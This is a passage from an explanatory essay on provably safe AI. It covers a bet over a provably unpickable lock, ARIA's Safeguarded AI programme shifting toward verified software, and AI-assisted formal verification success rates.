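One of the 14 projects on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list calls for a mechanical lock that can be proven impossible to pick. Hatfield-Dodds called it a compact test of the whole approach and bet Goldhaber that nobody would produce a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026.

Commenters immediately questioned the specification, asking whether an electronic device shaped like a key, with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors, would count as a pick. Omohundro answered that any security claim applies only to a specified class of attackers. A speed limit raises fewer questions of this kind, because a motor's speed is the same whether a fault or an attacker causes it.

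Goldhaber later put his chance of winning below 10 percent, because he had expected at least one relevant project to begin within six months and none had. The lack of projects is only weak evidence that such a lock is impossible, since nobody seems to have tried to build one. But it shows that a proposal can attract attention without anyone building even one of its simpler devices.

### A shift toward verified software

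Dalrymple's own research program, Safeguarded AI, has moved away from machines. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds it. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the original plan of early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, in the hope of building agreement that powerful AI should act only through verifiable "gatekeepers".

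In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said that part of its Safeguarded AI program would develop general tools for mathematical assurance, including the verification of software and hardware, instead of concentrating on the control of physical systems. By May 2026, the program's page listed better tools and cybersecurity as its focus. ARIA attributes the change to rapid progress in AI, not to the difficulty of physical systems. Still, software is easier to start with, because its specification doesn't have to include the mass of a load or the wear on a brake.

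AI has made verified software much cheaper to produce. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year. When AI had to write both the code and its proof, it completed 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean.

Drive manufacturers could use such tools to verify the code that compares speed with a limit. They would still have to measure the drive's reaction time, and machine builders would have to find out how fast the load can accelerate.
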